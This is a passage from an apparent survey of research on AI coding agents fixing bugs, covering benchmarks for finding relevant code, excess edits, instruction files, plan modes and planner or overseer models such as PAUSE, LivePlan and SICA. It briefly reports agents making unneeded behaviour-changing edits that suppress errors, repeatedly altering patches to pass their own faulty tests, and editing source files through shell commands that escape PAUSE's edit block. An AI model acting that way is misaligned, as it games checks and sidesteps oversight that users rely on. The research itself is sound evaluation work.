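A reviewer has to work out what each changed line does and whether it is safe. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority chose the repair with less excess change. The functions were short, and a large patch spread over many files would presumably take more effort to review.

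Unneeded changes can also break other code. In Goel and colleagues' study, 89% of the unneeded code blocks they examined changed the program's behaviour, for instance by suppressing an error on inputs that the benchmark's tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be improvements, but reviewers still have to check them. Goel and colleagues also cite older studies in which larger changes predicted more defects. Task difficulty could explain part of that link, since harder problems tend to need larger changes. The higher pass rate with the preservation prompt is more direct evidence, because the models and bugs were the same with and without it, but the prompt may have helped by hinting that most of the code was already correct.

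The argument applies less to tests. In a sample of 271 tasks, Goel and colleagues put small artificial bugs into the repaired code. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. A limit on total changed lines would discourage adding such tests, so a team should count code and tests separately.

Trimming a finished patch can break it. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each change and drop the ones they couldn't, the models found 35.5% of the unneeded code and broke 1.8% of the patches. An automatic method removed a block whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and about 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

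## Finding the relevant code before editing

An agent that never opens `customers.py` can't repair the loader in the invented shop. In RepoProbe, a model judge attributed about a fifth of the weak answers to missed files. If agents write narrow patches because they haven't seen the other relevant code, better search should reduce locality bias. Researchers have tested this by comparing the code agents read with the code their tasks require, and by giving agents better search tools.

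### The code that a task requires

*ContextBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,136 issues from 66 projects in eight programming languages. Its builders favoured issues that few agents had solved and issues with large or scattered reference patches, so its results describe hard tasks. Over four months, experienced developers marked the code that each issue requires, which the researchers call the gold context:

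1. An annotator starts from the reference patch and follows the links from each changed place, such as the functions it calls, the classes it inherits from and the data it receives.
2. GPT-5 receives only the marked code and writes several patches, typically five. The context is sufficient if at least one of them passes the tests.
3. A second annotator removes code that the repair doesn't need, and the two agree on a final version.
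4. If every patch fails, two more annotators repeat the process, and all three settle the result together.

The gold context averages four files and about 460 lines per issue. The annotators started from one patch, so another correct fix might require different code. The researchers checked 82 issues that each had two passing patches and found that the two contexts overlapped by 95% on average. However, the patches in each pair were equivalent, so a fix in another part of the program could still require different code.

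Recall is the share of the gold context that an agent retrieved, and precision is the share of the retrieved code that belongs to the gold context. Suppose that the shop's issue requires 30 lines in four files, and the agent reads parts of two of them:

| File | Lines required | Lines retrieved | Required lines retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| `customers.py` | 12 | 20 | 12 |
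| `labels.py` | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| `export.py` | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 18 |

The agent's line recall is 18/30 (60%), and its line precision is 18/60 (30%). Its file recall is 50%, and its file precision is 100%.

GPT-5's real line scores were almost the same as these. The researchers ran four models on 500 of the issues in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model searches with ordinary command-line tools.

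| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |

At line level, only GPT-5 and Sonnet favour recall over precision, although the researchers conclude that all the models do. Gemini and Devstral 2 read selectively and missed most of the required lines. Gemini made about 7.6 retrievals per issue at 26 lines each, or roughly 200 lines, so it couldn't have covered even half of the gold context on an average issue. GPT-5 read about 700 lines in fewer but much larger steps.

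The two models that found more of the required lines also resolved more issues. Finding those lines may have helped, or the two models may just be better at programming in general. Four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Agents also retrieve relevant code that they don't appear to use. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. The "usage drop", the share of the relevant code an agent had viewed but left off this list, was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Sonnet, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.44 for Devstral 2. The researchers blame this loss for failures in which the agent had found the right code. But the list is only the agent's own account. An agent could read `labels.py`, learn how the shop uses postcodes, and leave the file off the list because the patch doesn't touch it.

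### The right file but few of the right lines

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested search separately from repair, using a benchmark of 848 issues from 203 projects in ten languages. The agent returns a ranked list of the five regions it rates most relevant, without writing a patch. Each region is a file and a range of lines.

The researchers derived the reference lines from successful model runs instead of having people mark them from scratch. They kept only issues that strong models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had resolved in at least two runs. For each issue, they took the lines that all the successful runs had read, let a model add a few important passages that only some runs had read, and checked the result by hand.

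According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, general coding agents usually found the right files but covered only 14 to 19% of the relevant lines. Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and two other harnesses scored nearly the same. Running one harness with six different models did not close the gap between finding files and finding lines.

The low figure is partly due to the test's design. The reference averages 1,578 lines per issue, so five regions would have to average more than 300 lines each to cover it. Some of those lines are probably unnecessary, because an agent that opens a long file to check one function reads the whole file. ContextBench's annotators removed unnecessary code and ended up with less than a third as many lines per issue, although on a different set of tasks.

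A second experiment measured how much the missing lines mattered by having GPT-5.4 try to repair the issues while seeing only the regions each search method returned. In the table below, CoSIL and LocAgent are research systems that follow the links between pieces of code.

| Source of the visible code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Reference lines | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 59.3% |
| Codex | 50.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 50.0% |
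| Claude Code | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 47.7% |
| LocAgent | 44.7% |
| AweAgent | 41.3% |
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 26.0% |
| Random regions | 4.7% |

Codex's selection covered less than a fifth of the reference lines but led to 84% as many repairs as the complete reference. Most of the lines it left out were therefore unnecessary for most repairs. Of the 15 measures Zhang and colleagues compared, total line recall had the weakest linear correlation with repair success, although it ranked the search methods fairly well. Every rate in the table matches a whole number of issues out of 300, so the experiment probably used 300 of the 848 issues. With a sample of that size, the differences between Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands could be due to chance, but CoSIL's lead over them probably isn't.

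The researchers also gave the repair model different shares of the reference regions. On the easier issues, most repairs failed when the model received less than half of the regions, and the success rate jumped as the share rose from 50% to 75%, as The Decoder reports. Irrelevant extra code did little harm. These results are compatible with the success of agents that covered only 14 to 19% of the lines, because the experiment removed whole regions, whereas an agent can reach most regions and list only a few lines from each. A narrow search risks missing a region altogether, as the shop's agent would if it read only the file named in the error message.

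### LocAgent: a graph that the model can search

A bug report often describes only a symptom whose cause is several function calls away. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a graph of the project to help them follow such connections. The graph's nodes are folders, files, classes and functions, and its links represent containment, imports, function calls and class inheritance. A program builds the graph from a project's Python files in a few seconds.

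GraphScent uses a similar map but passes relevance scores along its links with a fixed formula. LocAgent lets the model decide which links to follow, using three tools. In the shop, the search could go like this:

1. The model picks keywords from the issue, such as "invoice" and "postcode".
2. `SearchEntity` matches the keywords to pieces of code and returns the function in `invoice.py` that creates invoices.
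3. `TraverseGraph` follows the calls from that function and reaches the loader in `customers.py`. Followed in the other direction, the links lead from the loader to the functions in `labels.py` and `export.py` that also call it.
4. `RetrieveEntity` returns the complete code of the loader, and the model works out how an empty postcode leads to the crash.
5. The model ranks the places that need changes.

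LocAgent then repeats the search and combines the rankings. A place receives 1/*r* points each time it appears at rank *r*. If three searches rank the loader first, first and third, it scores 1 + 1 + 1/3, or about 2.33. If they rank the invoice function second, second and first, it scores 1/2 + 1/2 + 1, or 2. The loader comes first in the combined list even though one search ranked it third.

Chen, Tang and colleagues tested LocAgent mainly with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 274 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. A search counted as successful only if its top ten results included every function that the reference patch changed. LocAgent succeeded on 77.4% of issues, compared with 70.1% for OpenHands, 64.6% for SWE-agent and 58.8% for Agentless, all with the same model. Agentless takes the model through a fixed procedure, from the project's file structure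 down to individual locations, instead of letting it explore freely.

Every method did worse as the graph distance increased between the functions mentioned in the issue and the functions that needed changing. One would expect this from locality bias, although distant causes are harder for people to find too.

The graph accounts for only part of LocAgent's accuracy. The researchers removed one tool at a time from a version that used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which they had trained on successful searches. Without `TraverseGraph`, its success rate fell from 71.5% to 66.1%. Limiting the tool to one link at a time lowered the rate almost as much, to 66.8%, so most of the tool's value came from following several links in one step. Removing the keyword tool instead lowered the rate to 53.3%.

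LocAgent's lead was also smaller on newer issues. On Loc-Bench, a set of 560 tasks that includes feature requests and performance problems as well as bugs, it found all the relevant functions in 59.3% of cases, compared with 59.1% for OpenHands. Its lead was larger for finding files, 83.4% to 79.8%. Chen, Tang and colleagues suggest that LocAgent did less well on other kinds of task because they had trained and adapted it mostly on bug reports.

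### Repository memory: searching past changes

A developer who has worked on a project for years often knows where a certain kind of bug tends to come from. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* describes an attempt to give LocAgent similar knowledge from the project's change history. It adds two collections of information:

- Past commits: the agent can search the messages of the 7,000 commits before the issue, then open a commit to see its changes and any linked issue.
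- File summaries: a model describes what each of the 200 most frequently edited files does, and the agent can search these descriptions.

The researchers excluded commits made after the issue, along with earlier issues whose text overlapped with it, so that the agent couldn't look up the fix.

In one of their examples, Django generated a migration file, a Python file that updates a database, without an import statement it needed. LocAgent found some of the code involved but stopped before reaching the cause. A search of the file summaries for "generates a migration file that is missing an import statement" ranks `serializer.py` second. According to its summary, the file turns Python objects into text and supplies the necessary import statements. The fault was in the code that supplies them. Without the summary, the agent would have had to trace a long series of calls across several folders.

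With the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the top five files included all the relevant ones for 71.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues without memory and 76.5% with it. On 130 newer issues from SWE-bench-live, memory raised the rate from 63.1% to 66.2%, a difference of only four issues.

The researchers conclude that projects with long histories benefit most, but their results show only that projects with the shortest histories benefit least. In projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, memory lowered the success rate from 67.4% to 54.3%, probably because the agent followed irrelevant leads. Above that level, more history didn't bring larger gains. Pytest, with about 12,000 commits, gained 16.7 points, while Astropy, with about 31,000, gained nothing. Each of these two results comes from about 20 issues.

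Building the memory for SymPy, the project with the longest history, took about 45 minutes. At the reported average of $0.23 per summary, 200 files cost about $46. Once built, the memory is cheap to use. With it, the agent followed fewer links in the graph and opened fewer pieces of code, because it could start from a likely file.

Both remedies improved localization more than they improved repairs:

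| Change | Model | Correct localization | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless to LocAgent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% to 73.4% (functions) | 26.3% to 27.9% |
| LocAgent without memory to LocAgent with memory | GPT-4o | 71.6% to 76.5% (files) | 37.0% to 40.4% |

LocAgent found the right functions for 15 percentage points more of the issues, but resolved only 1.6 points more with one attempt per issue and 4.0 points more with ten. The memory experiment generated ten patches per issue and used tests to choose one, which may be why more of its gain in localization carried over to repairs. A model that only occasionally writes a good patch, even when it has the right location, needs several attempts to benefit from better search.

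### Why simple search can do as well

ContextBench also compared five harnesses, all running GPT-5 on the same 500 issues. Prometheus, like LocAgent, searches a graph of the project.

| Harness | How it searches | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Command line | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Fixed procedure | 60.9% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
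| SWE-agent | Special file tools | 72.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file tools | 73.3% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Graph | 71.7% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

The simple baseline had the highest line recall, and the researchers suggest that the other harnesses may be over-engineered. However, three of those four harnesses found more of the right files than the baseline and resolved slightly more issues. Prometheus, for example, resolved 20 more. That difference could be chance, but it is hardly evidence that elaborate search makes repairs worse.

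LocAgent's gains and ContextBench's result can both be right, partly because the experiments used different models. LocAgent's gains come from models released in 2024, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A stronger model can follow the connections in a project without a graph. It can search for the loader's name, open each file in the results and see which functions call it. The graph then saves steps but adds little the model couldn't find on its own.

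Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, provide evidence for this explanation. They trained small models to search with an ordinary terminal, using reinforcement learning with the reward

*r* = F1(files) + F1(modules) + F1(functions).

F1 combines precision and recall, as the Ask-F1 score does for questions. The 14-billion-parameter model, which searches through a terminal, reached a function-level F1 of 40.3% on SWE-bench Verified. RepoNavigator, which has a tool for jumping to definitions, reached 34.1% with a trained model more than twice as large. When both setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the terminal setup reached 61.8% and RepoNavigator reached 43.6%.

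The second comparison depends on a small detail of the harness. Sonnet scored 61.8% with a reminder to submit its answer and 0.4% without one, presumably because it seldom submitted anything without the reminder. Leaving out a detail like this could make a good search method look useless, so comparing whole harnesses is a poor way to judge their search tools.

The size of LocAgent's advantage also depends on the system it is compared with. Its largest lead was over Agentless, which can't explore freely. That lead nearly disappeared in the repository memory experiments, where GPT-4o found all the relevant files within its top five for 71.6% of issues with LocAgent and 71.4% with Agentless. LocAgent was clearly better only when the first file had to be right. The benchmarks also differ in scope, since LocAgent had to name the places that needed changes, whereas ContextBench also includes the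 code that an agent has to understand but not edit.

Graph systems also differ in how well they perform. In SWE-Explore's repair test, the regions CoSIL chose led to almost as many repairs as the reference lines, while the regions LocAgent chose led to fewer than those chosen by the simple Mini-SWE-Agent. A better test would run one current model in the same harness with and without a graph tool, on issues whose cause is several function calls away from the symptom. If a graph still helps strong models, it should help most on those issues.

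### Instruction files for agents

Developers can also write down the context an agent needs in AGENTS.md, a file of background information and instructions that the harness loads at the start of a session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) tested such files with several coding agents, on SWE-bench issues and on a new benchmark. The files did not significantly improve performance, although the agents generally followed the instructions and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result. The extra work uses more tokens, so a file that doesn't lead to more repairs can make each repair more expensive.

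Agents follow these files, so a file's effect depends on its contents. A note that all customer data passes through `customers.py` could lead the shop's agent straight to the loader. An instruction to run every test before submitting would lengthen every task, even when running them all makes no difference. A file could also contain the abstain-or-fix instruction, which reduced needless edits when it was part of the prompt.

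The way an agent receives the information may matter too. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared giving agents a complete AGENTS.md file with hinting that they could look up notes when necessary. The notes matched the file for one project but were a larger, automatically generated wiki for the others, so a difference between the two conditions could come from the content rather than how the agent received it. The paper also cites a study in which instruction files saved Codex agents time and tokens, so their effect on efficiency isn't settled.

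*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both experiments under null or conflicting results. It advises teams to measure the effects of their context files and to maintain them like configuration. One of its examples is a file that gives three inconsistent counts of its own contents. An outdated file could be worse than no file, since the agent is likely to rely on it.

### Poor patches in the right place

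Some agents find the right code and still write a bad patch. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses to find out how common this is. Most of the researchers are affiliated with AWS AI Labs, and Columbia University's DAPLab also presents the work on its website.

The researchers compared each failed run with the reference patch. They calculated what share of the changed files the agent had opened, what share of the changed functions it had read, and what share of those functions it had edited. They assigned the failure to the earliest stage with a share below 50%. If all three shares were at least 50%, they counted the run as having edited the right code badly. The table gives the results for three of the models in SWE-agent. PolyBench Verified is a set of issues in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

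| Model and benchmark | Didn't open the files | Didn't read the functions | Edited the wrong functions | Edited the right functions badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, PolyBench | 28.0% | 39.8% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
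| Qwen3 8B, SWE-bench Verified | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, PolyBench | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that localization is not the main reason capable models fail. That conclusion fits SWE-bench Verified but not PolyBench, where 58 to 68% of the five stronger models' failures came before the agent had read most of the relevant functions. Contamination may explain part of the difference, because it makes localization look easier on well-known issues.

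The failures classed as bad edits to the right functions also include some patches that were too narrow. If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent edits one of them, it has edited exactly 50% and passes the threshold. When the researchers looked more closely at 914 of these failures on SWE-bench Verified, they found that the agent had changed the wrong function in the right file in 161 cases and that its fix was incomplete in another 64, together about a quarter of the total.

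An agent can also edit the right function without having seen the other code it needed. The reference patches changed 1.4 files on average, while ContextBench's annotators found that resolving an issue requires looking at about four. In the Kubernetes example, the agents changed the right mounting function but didn't adapt its caller. If they never read the caller, and its code would have shown them what to change, then their mistake would look like bad editing but would really be a failure to find the relevant code.

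### Losing a correct fix

In the largest group of the 914 failures, the agent reaches the right code and then undoes or abandons its own progress. Kim and colleagues call this coherence collapse. It accounts for 39.7% of the 914, or 22.6% of all failures in that harness and benchmark. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but the final patch contained none of those edits. In another 97, it wrote code similar to the reference patch and later overwrote or damaged that code.

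In five of those 97 runs, the earlier version was identical to the reference patch. The researchers submitted these five versions to the benchmark, and all of them passed. Continuing to edit after writing a correct fix resembles the needless edits on stale bug reports, since the code is already right in both cases. But the agent couldn't see the hidden tests, so it may have had no good reason to think it was finished.

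Kim and colleagues propose a checkpoint that saves an edit once the existing tests pass and protects it from later changes. They picked the five cases by comparing them with the reference patch, so the result shows that the agents had lost correct fixes but doesn't show that a checkpoint would have recognized them. Existing tests often pass on incomplete fixes, so a checkpoint could also lock in a narrow patch. Even if it rescued the 30 runs that had come closest to the reference patch, it would prevent only about 2% of the failures.

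The labels describe what happened to the edits but not why. The method of Pandya and colleagues, which looks for agents that note a conflict and then ignore it, could help explain why. An agent that changes the code only to make a contradiction disappear would count, but not one that overwrites a good fix after gathering new evidence. The method doesn't need a reference patch, so a team could use it while an agent is working.

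### How much missing context explains

To measure the effect of missing context, Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 that a file was relevant whenever it opened one that the reference patch changed. Its resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, a net gain of 23 issues, compared with the 170 it had failed without the messages. The message appeared in 490 of the 500 runs, so GPT-5 almost always opened at least one of the right files without help. The test doesn't show how much GPT-5 would have gained from being shown files it never opened.

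The researchers also tried a version that doesn't require the reference patch. It confirmed a file if at least three of six other models had opened it when working on the same issue. The rate rose to 69.0%, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.08). GPT-5 resolved 39 issues it had previously failed, but failed 24 it had previously resolved. Only about half of the confirmed files were actually relevant, which may explain some of the new failures.

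SWE-Explore's repair test gives a somewhat larger estimate. Replacing Codex's regions with the complete reference lines raised the success rate from 50.3% to 59.7% and cut failures by about a fifth. The other 40.3% of issues remained unresolved, although strong models had solved all of them before. Those models could search further and run the program as they worked, while the repair model had only a fixed selection of code.

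For strong models on familiar, mostly Python projects, missing context therefore seems to explain a minority of failed repairs. The PolyBench results suggest a larger share on less familiar code, but nobody has run the same confirmation test there. Such a test would also have to show agents the relevant files, because many agents on PolyBench never opened them.

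## Planning before the first edit

An agent that has found the right code can still start editing before it has worked out what the code implies. Planning adds a step between reading and editing. The harness can block edits until a person approves a plan, the instructions can include one general plan for all bugs, or a second model can plan the specific repair while the agent is working.

### Plan modes in current products

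Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes plan mode in Claude Code. The agent can read files, run commands to explore the project and write a plan, but the harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. A second model reviews the exploratory commands. If that model isn't available, the harness asks the user for approval before running any command outside a fixed read-only list. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning. The user can also rewrite the plan before choosing.

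The block doesn't apply in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, examined plan mode in December and found that it was mainly a short prompt and that the editing tool remained available to the model. Anthropic may have made the mode stricter since then, or the harness may have offered the tool but blocked calls to it.

Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar mode, in which the agent can also ask clarifying questions. OpenAI's Codex documentation recommends a read-only mode to users who want to plan without making changes. Planning is optional in all three products. Snowflake's default mode starts implementing immediately, and on most subscriptions Claude Code starts in a mode that nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

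A plan mode prevents an early edit but leaves the user to judge the plan. If the invented shop's agent proposes to skip missing postcodes in line 88 of `invoice.py`, the owner can't see from the plan that `labels.py` has the same fault. The mode should help more when a bug report is out of date, because a user who reads the plan can object that a colleague has already fixed the bug. The makers' pages include no measurements of either effect. CodeTaste's separate planning step helped some models but not others.

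### A general plan for every bug

Many harnesses include the same short plan in the instructions for every bug. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined whether agents follow such a plan and whether it helps. They analysed 21,120 trajectories from the harness SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases:

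1. Navigate: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduce: write and run a new test that shows the bug.
3. Patch: edit the program.
4. Validate: run the new test again and write further ones.

Nothing in the harness enforces this order. The researchers therefore had a program assign each action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on a sample of 320 actions. If Φ is the set of phases in the plan and *S* is the set of phases that occur in the trajectory, the measures of compliance are:

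- Phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ *S*| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order compliance: POC = *L* / |Φ|, where *L* is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order.
- Phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *S*|, which falls when the agent adds phases of its own.
- Plan compliance: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

Four possible runs of the shop's agent would score as follows.

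| Sequence of phases | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigate, run the existing tests, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The measures show whether a phase occurred but not whether the agent did it well. An agent that reads only `invoice.py`, reproduces the crash, changes line 88 and repeats its test gets a perfect score, even though the address labels still crash. An agent can therefore have high compliance and still show locality bias.

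### How changes to the plan affected repairs

The researchers compared the standard plan with seven other settings on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The table leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which often failed to write valid tool calls when the plan changed.

| Setting | Issues resolved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, clearly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
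| No reproduction phase | Fewer for all three |
| No validation phase | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, clearly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Almost the same for all three |
| Patch before reproduction | 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for the other two |
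| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all three |

Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models mostly read some code and patched it, skipping reproduction or validation. That resembles action bias, and even a short plan reduced it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small followed much of the standard workflow without instructions. Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching even when the plan put patching first, which doesn't fit a general tendency to edit as soon as possible.

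An incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and resolved fewer issues with a plan that left out reproduction than with no plan. The models apparently took the omission as an instruction not to reproduce the bug. The reproduce-only prompt for stale bug reports was also incomplete because it didn't tell the agent what to do if the bug failed to appear.

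Adding useful work to the start of the plan could also lower success. When the plan started with the project's existing tests, their long output led DeepSeek-V3 to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug. Each model also resolved between 11 and 34 issues only without the standard plan, although chance explains many of these. In the stable cases the researchers read, the plan led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

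Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that following the standard plan helps all agents resolve more issues. But resolved runs had significantly higher compliance than unresolved runs for only two of the four models, and for GPT-5 mini they had lower compliance. That model followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. Reminders raised success for every model but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so better compliance can't explain the other models' gains.

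The researchers also repeated the experiment on 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where compliance was 13% lower on average. They chose tasks that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan, so any comparison of success rates favours that plan.

### PAUSE: one plan at the first edit

A general plan can include finding the cause of a crash, but not what the cause is. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide a plan for the specific bug when the agent first tries to change the program. The coding agent's own model is called the executor, and a separate model, the planner, writes the plan.

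Let Π be the set of source-code files in the project. PAUSE checks each proposed action *a* against the rule

*q*(*a*) = [*a* is a request to the file editor] ∧ [the target of *a* is in Π].

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent investigates as usual. Reproduction scripts and other scratch files are outside Π, so the agent can write them freely.
2. At the first action with *q*(*a*) = 1, PAUSE blocks the edit before the harness runs it.
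3. The planner receives the issue and the transcript up to that point, without the blocked edit or the reasoning attached to it. It writes one plan that names the likely cause, the code to change and the intended repair.
4. PAUSE adds the plan to the agent's conversation as a user message.
5. The agent continues with its history and files intact. It can make the blocked edit after all or do something else, and PAUSE doesn't intervene again.

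In the shop example, PAUSE would step in when the agent tries to change line 88. If the agent has already read `customers.py`, the planner can point out that the loader produces the missing value. If the agent has read only `invoice.py`, the planner can identify the loader as a possible source but can't check, because it has no tools for opening files. PAUSE can therefore help an agent interpret the code it has read, but can't supply evidence from files the agent hasn't opened.

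PAUSE doesn't interrupt an agent that never tries to edit, so it doesn't affect correct abstentions. But when an agent is about to make a needless edit, the planner has to write a repair plan, and the published description includes no separate option for reporting that the bug is gone. The researchers didn't test PAUSE on bugs that were already fixed.

### Comparison with LivePlan and SICA

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) present another method, LivePlan, in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. LivePlan intervenes when it detects signs of trouble. Like the monitor for blocked tasks, it applies fixed rules to the trajectory without calling a model. The rules cover ten kinds of problem, including "premature patching", in which the agent edits before it has located the bug. LivePlan blocks that edit and gives the agent advice, but it lets the agent proceed after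 five consecutive blocks. Other rules detect repeated actions, a missing validation phase or seven consecutive steps in one phase. A stronger model can write the advice, but at most once every five steps.

The third method comes from SICA, a coding agent designed to improve its own code (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*). A separate model, the overseer, reviews the agent's work every 30 seconds by default and after important events. It can send the agent a message or stop it.

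Patel and colleagues compared the three methods in SWE-agent. The executor was Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, and GPT-5.6 Sol served as planner, advisor and overseer. The tasks were all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The costs below are for GPT-5.6 Sol only.

| Method | Verified: resolved | Verified: cost | Multilingual: resolved | Multilingual: cost |
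|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50.2% | $0 | 28.3% | $0 |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | $26.10 | 39.3% | $16.41 |
| SICA's overseer | 67.6% | $231.71 | 44.3% | $159.63 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | $26.13 | 43.0% | $23.68 |

PAUSE's abstract reports its gains with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. The gain on Verified is 14.8 points, or 29% in relative terms, and the gain on Multilingual is 14.7 points, or 52%. In OpenHands, PAUSE raised the rate on Verified from 45.4% to 62.2%, a gain of 16.8 points, or 37%. LivePlan's headline gain of "up to 15.2%" is also in points. In that experiment, the executor's rate more than doubled, from 13.2% to 28.4%.

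The evidence that PAUSE is more effective than LivePlan is weaker. PAUSE's leads of 3.2 and 3.7 points could each be due to chance (*p* = 0.11 and 0.18), although both favor PAUSE. PAUSE also cost 44% more than LivePlan on Multilingual, although Patel and colleagues describe the planner costs as similar. SICA's lead over PAUSE could also be due to chance. SICA's overseer cost about nine times as much as PAUSE's planner on Verified and seven times on Multilingual, and the agent itself used about twice as many tokens.

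PAUSE's planner costs about five cents per issue. The executor's token use fell by 5.3% on Verified in SWE-agent but rose by 4.9% in OpenHands and in a third harness, Pi. The gain in Pi was only 6.0 points. Agents there sometimes changed source files with shell commands, which don't trigger PAUSE, so some runs never received a plan.

The benefit also varied between tasks. PAUSE resolved 12 of the 45 hardest issues in Verified, compared with 5 for the agent alone and 8 for SICA. But in Rust, all three methods resolved fewer issues than the agent alone, with PAUSE resolving 16 of 43 compared with the agent's 19.

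### Whether planning or the stronger model brings the gain

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than Qwen3-coder, so the gains could come from its knowledge of how to fix the bug rather than from planning itself. A run in which Qwen3-coder writes its own plan would help separate these explanations. Patel and colleagues didn't publish such a run for live agents, but they included self-planning in a test on failed runs.

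In that test, they restored each failed OpenHands run to the agent's last recorded reasoning step before its first source edit, added a message, and let the agent continue with the rest of its original budget. The table gives the number of failed runs that then succeeded.

| Message added | Qwen3-coder (of 223 failures) | Devstral-small (of 174 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 14 |
| Request to reconsider the last reasoning step | 13 | 17 |
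| Plan from the executor's own model | 12 | 20 |
| Plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 12 |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 53 |

Qwen3-coder recovered three more of its failed tasks when it wrote its own plan than when it received no message, and 70 more when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the plan. Most of the gain therefore depends on which model writes the plan. The test included only tasks that Qwen3-coder had already failed, so self-planning might do better on an ordinary mix of tasks. Still, the result gives little reason to expect much from telling a small model to plan before it edits.

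LivePlan's results support this view. In one version, the rules triggered only prewritten messages, so the agent got no help from a stronger model. The table shows the share of Python issues resolved in SWE-bench Pro.

| Executor | Alone | Prewritten messages | Advice from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

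The prewritten messages produced between a quarter and two fifths of the full gain. Interrupting a bad habit may therefore help on its own, but specific advice helps more. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues say that meaningful intervention requires a stronger advisor.

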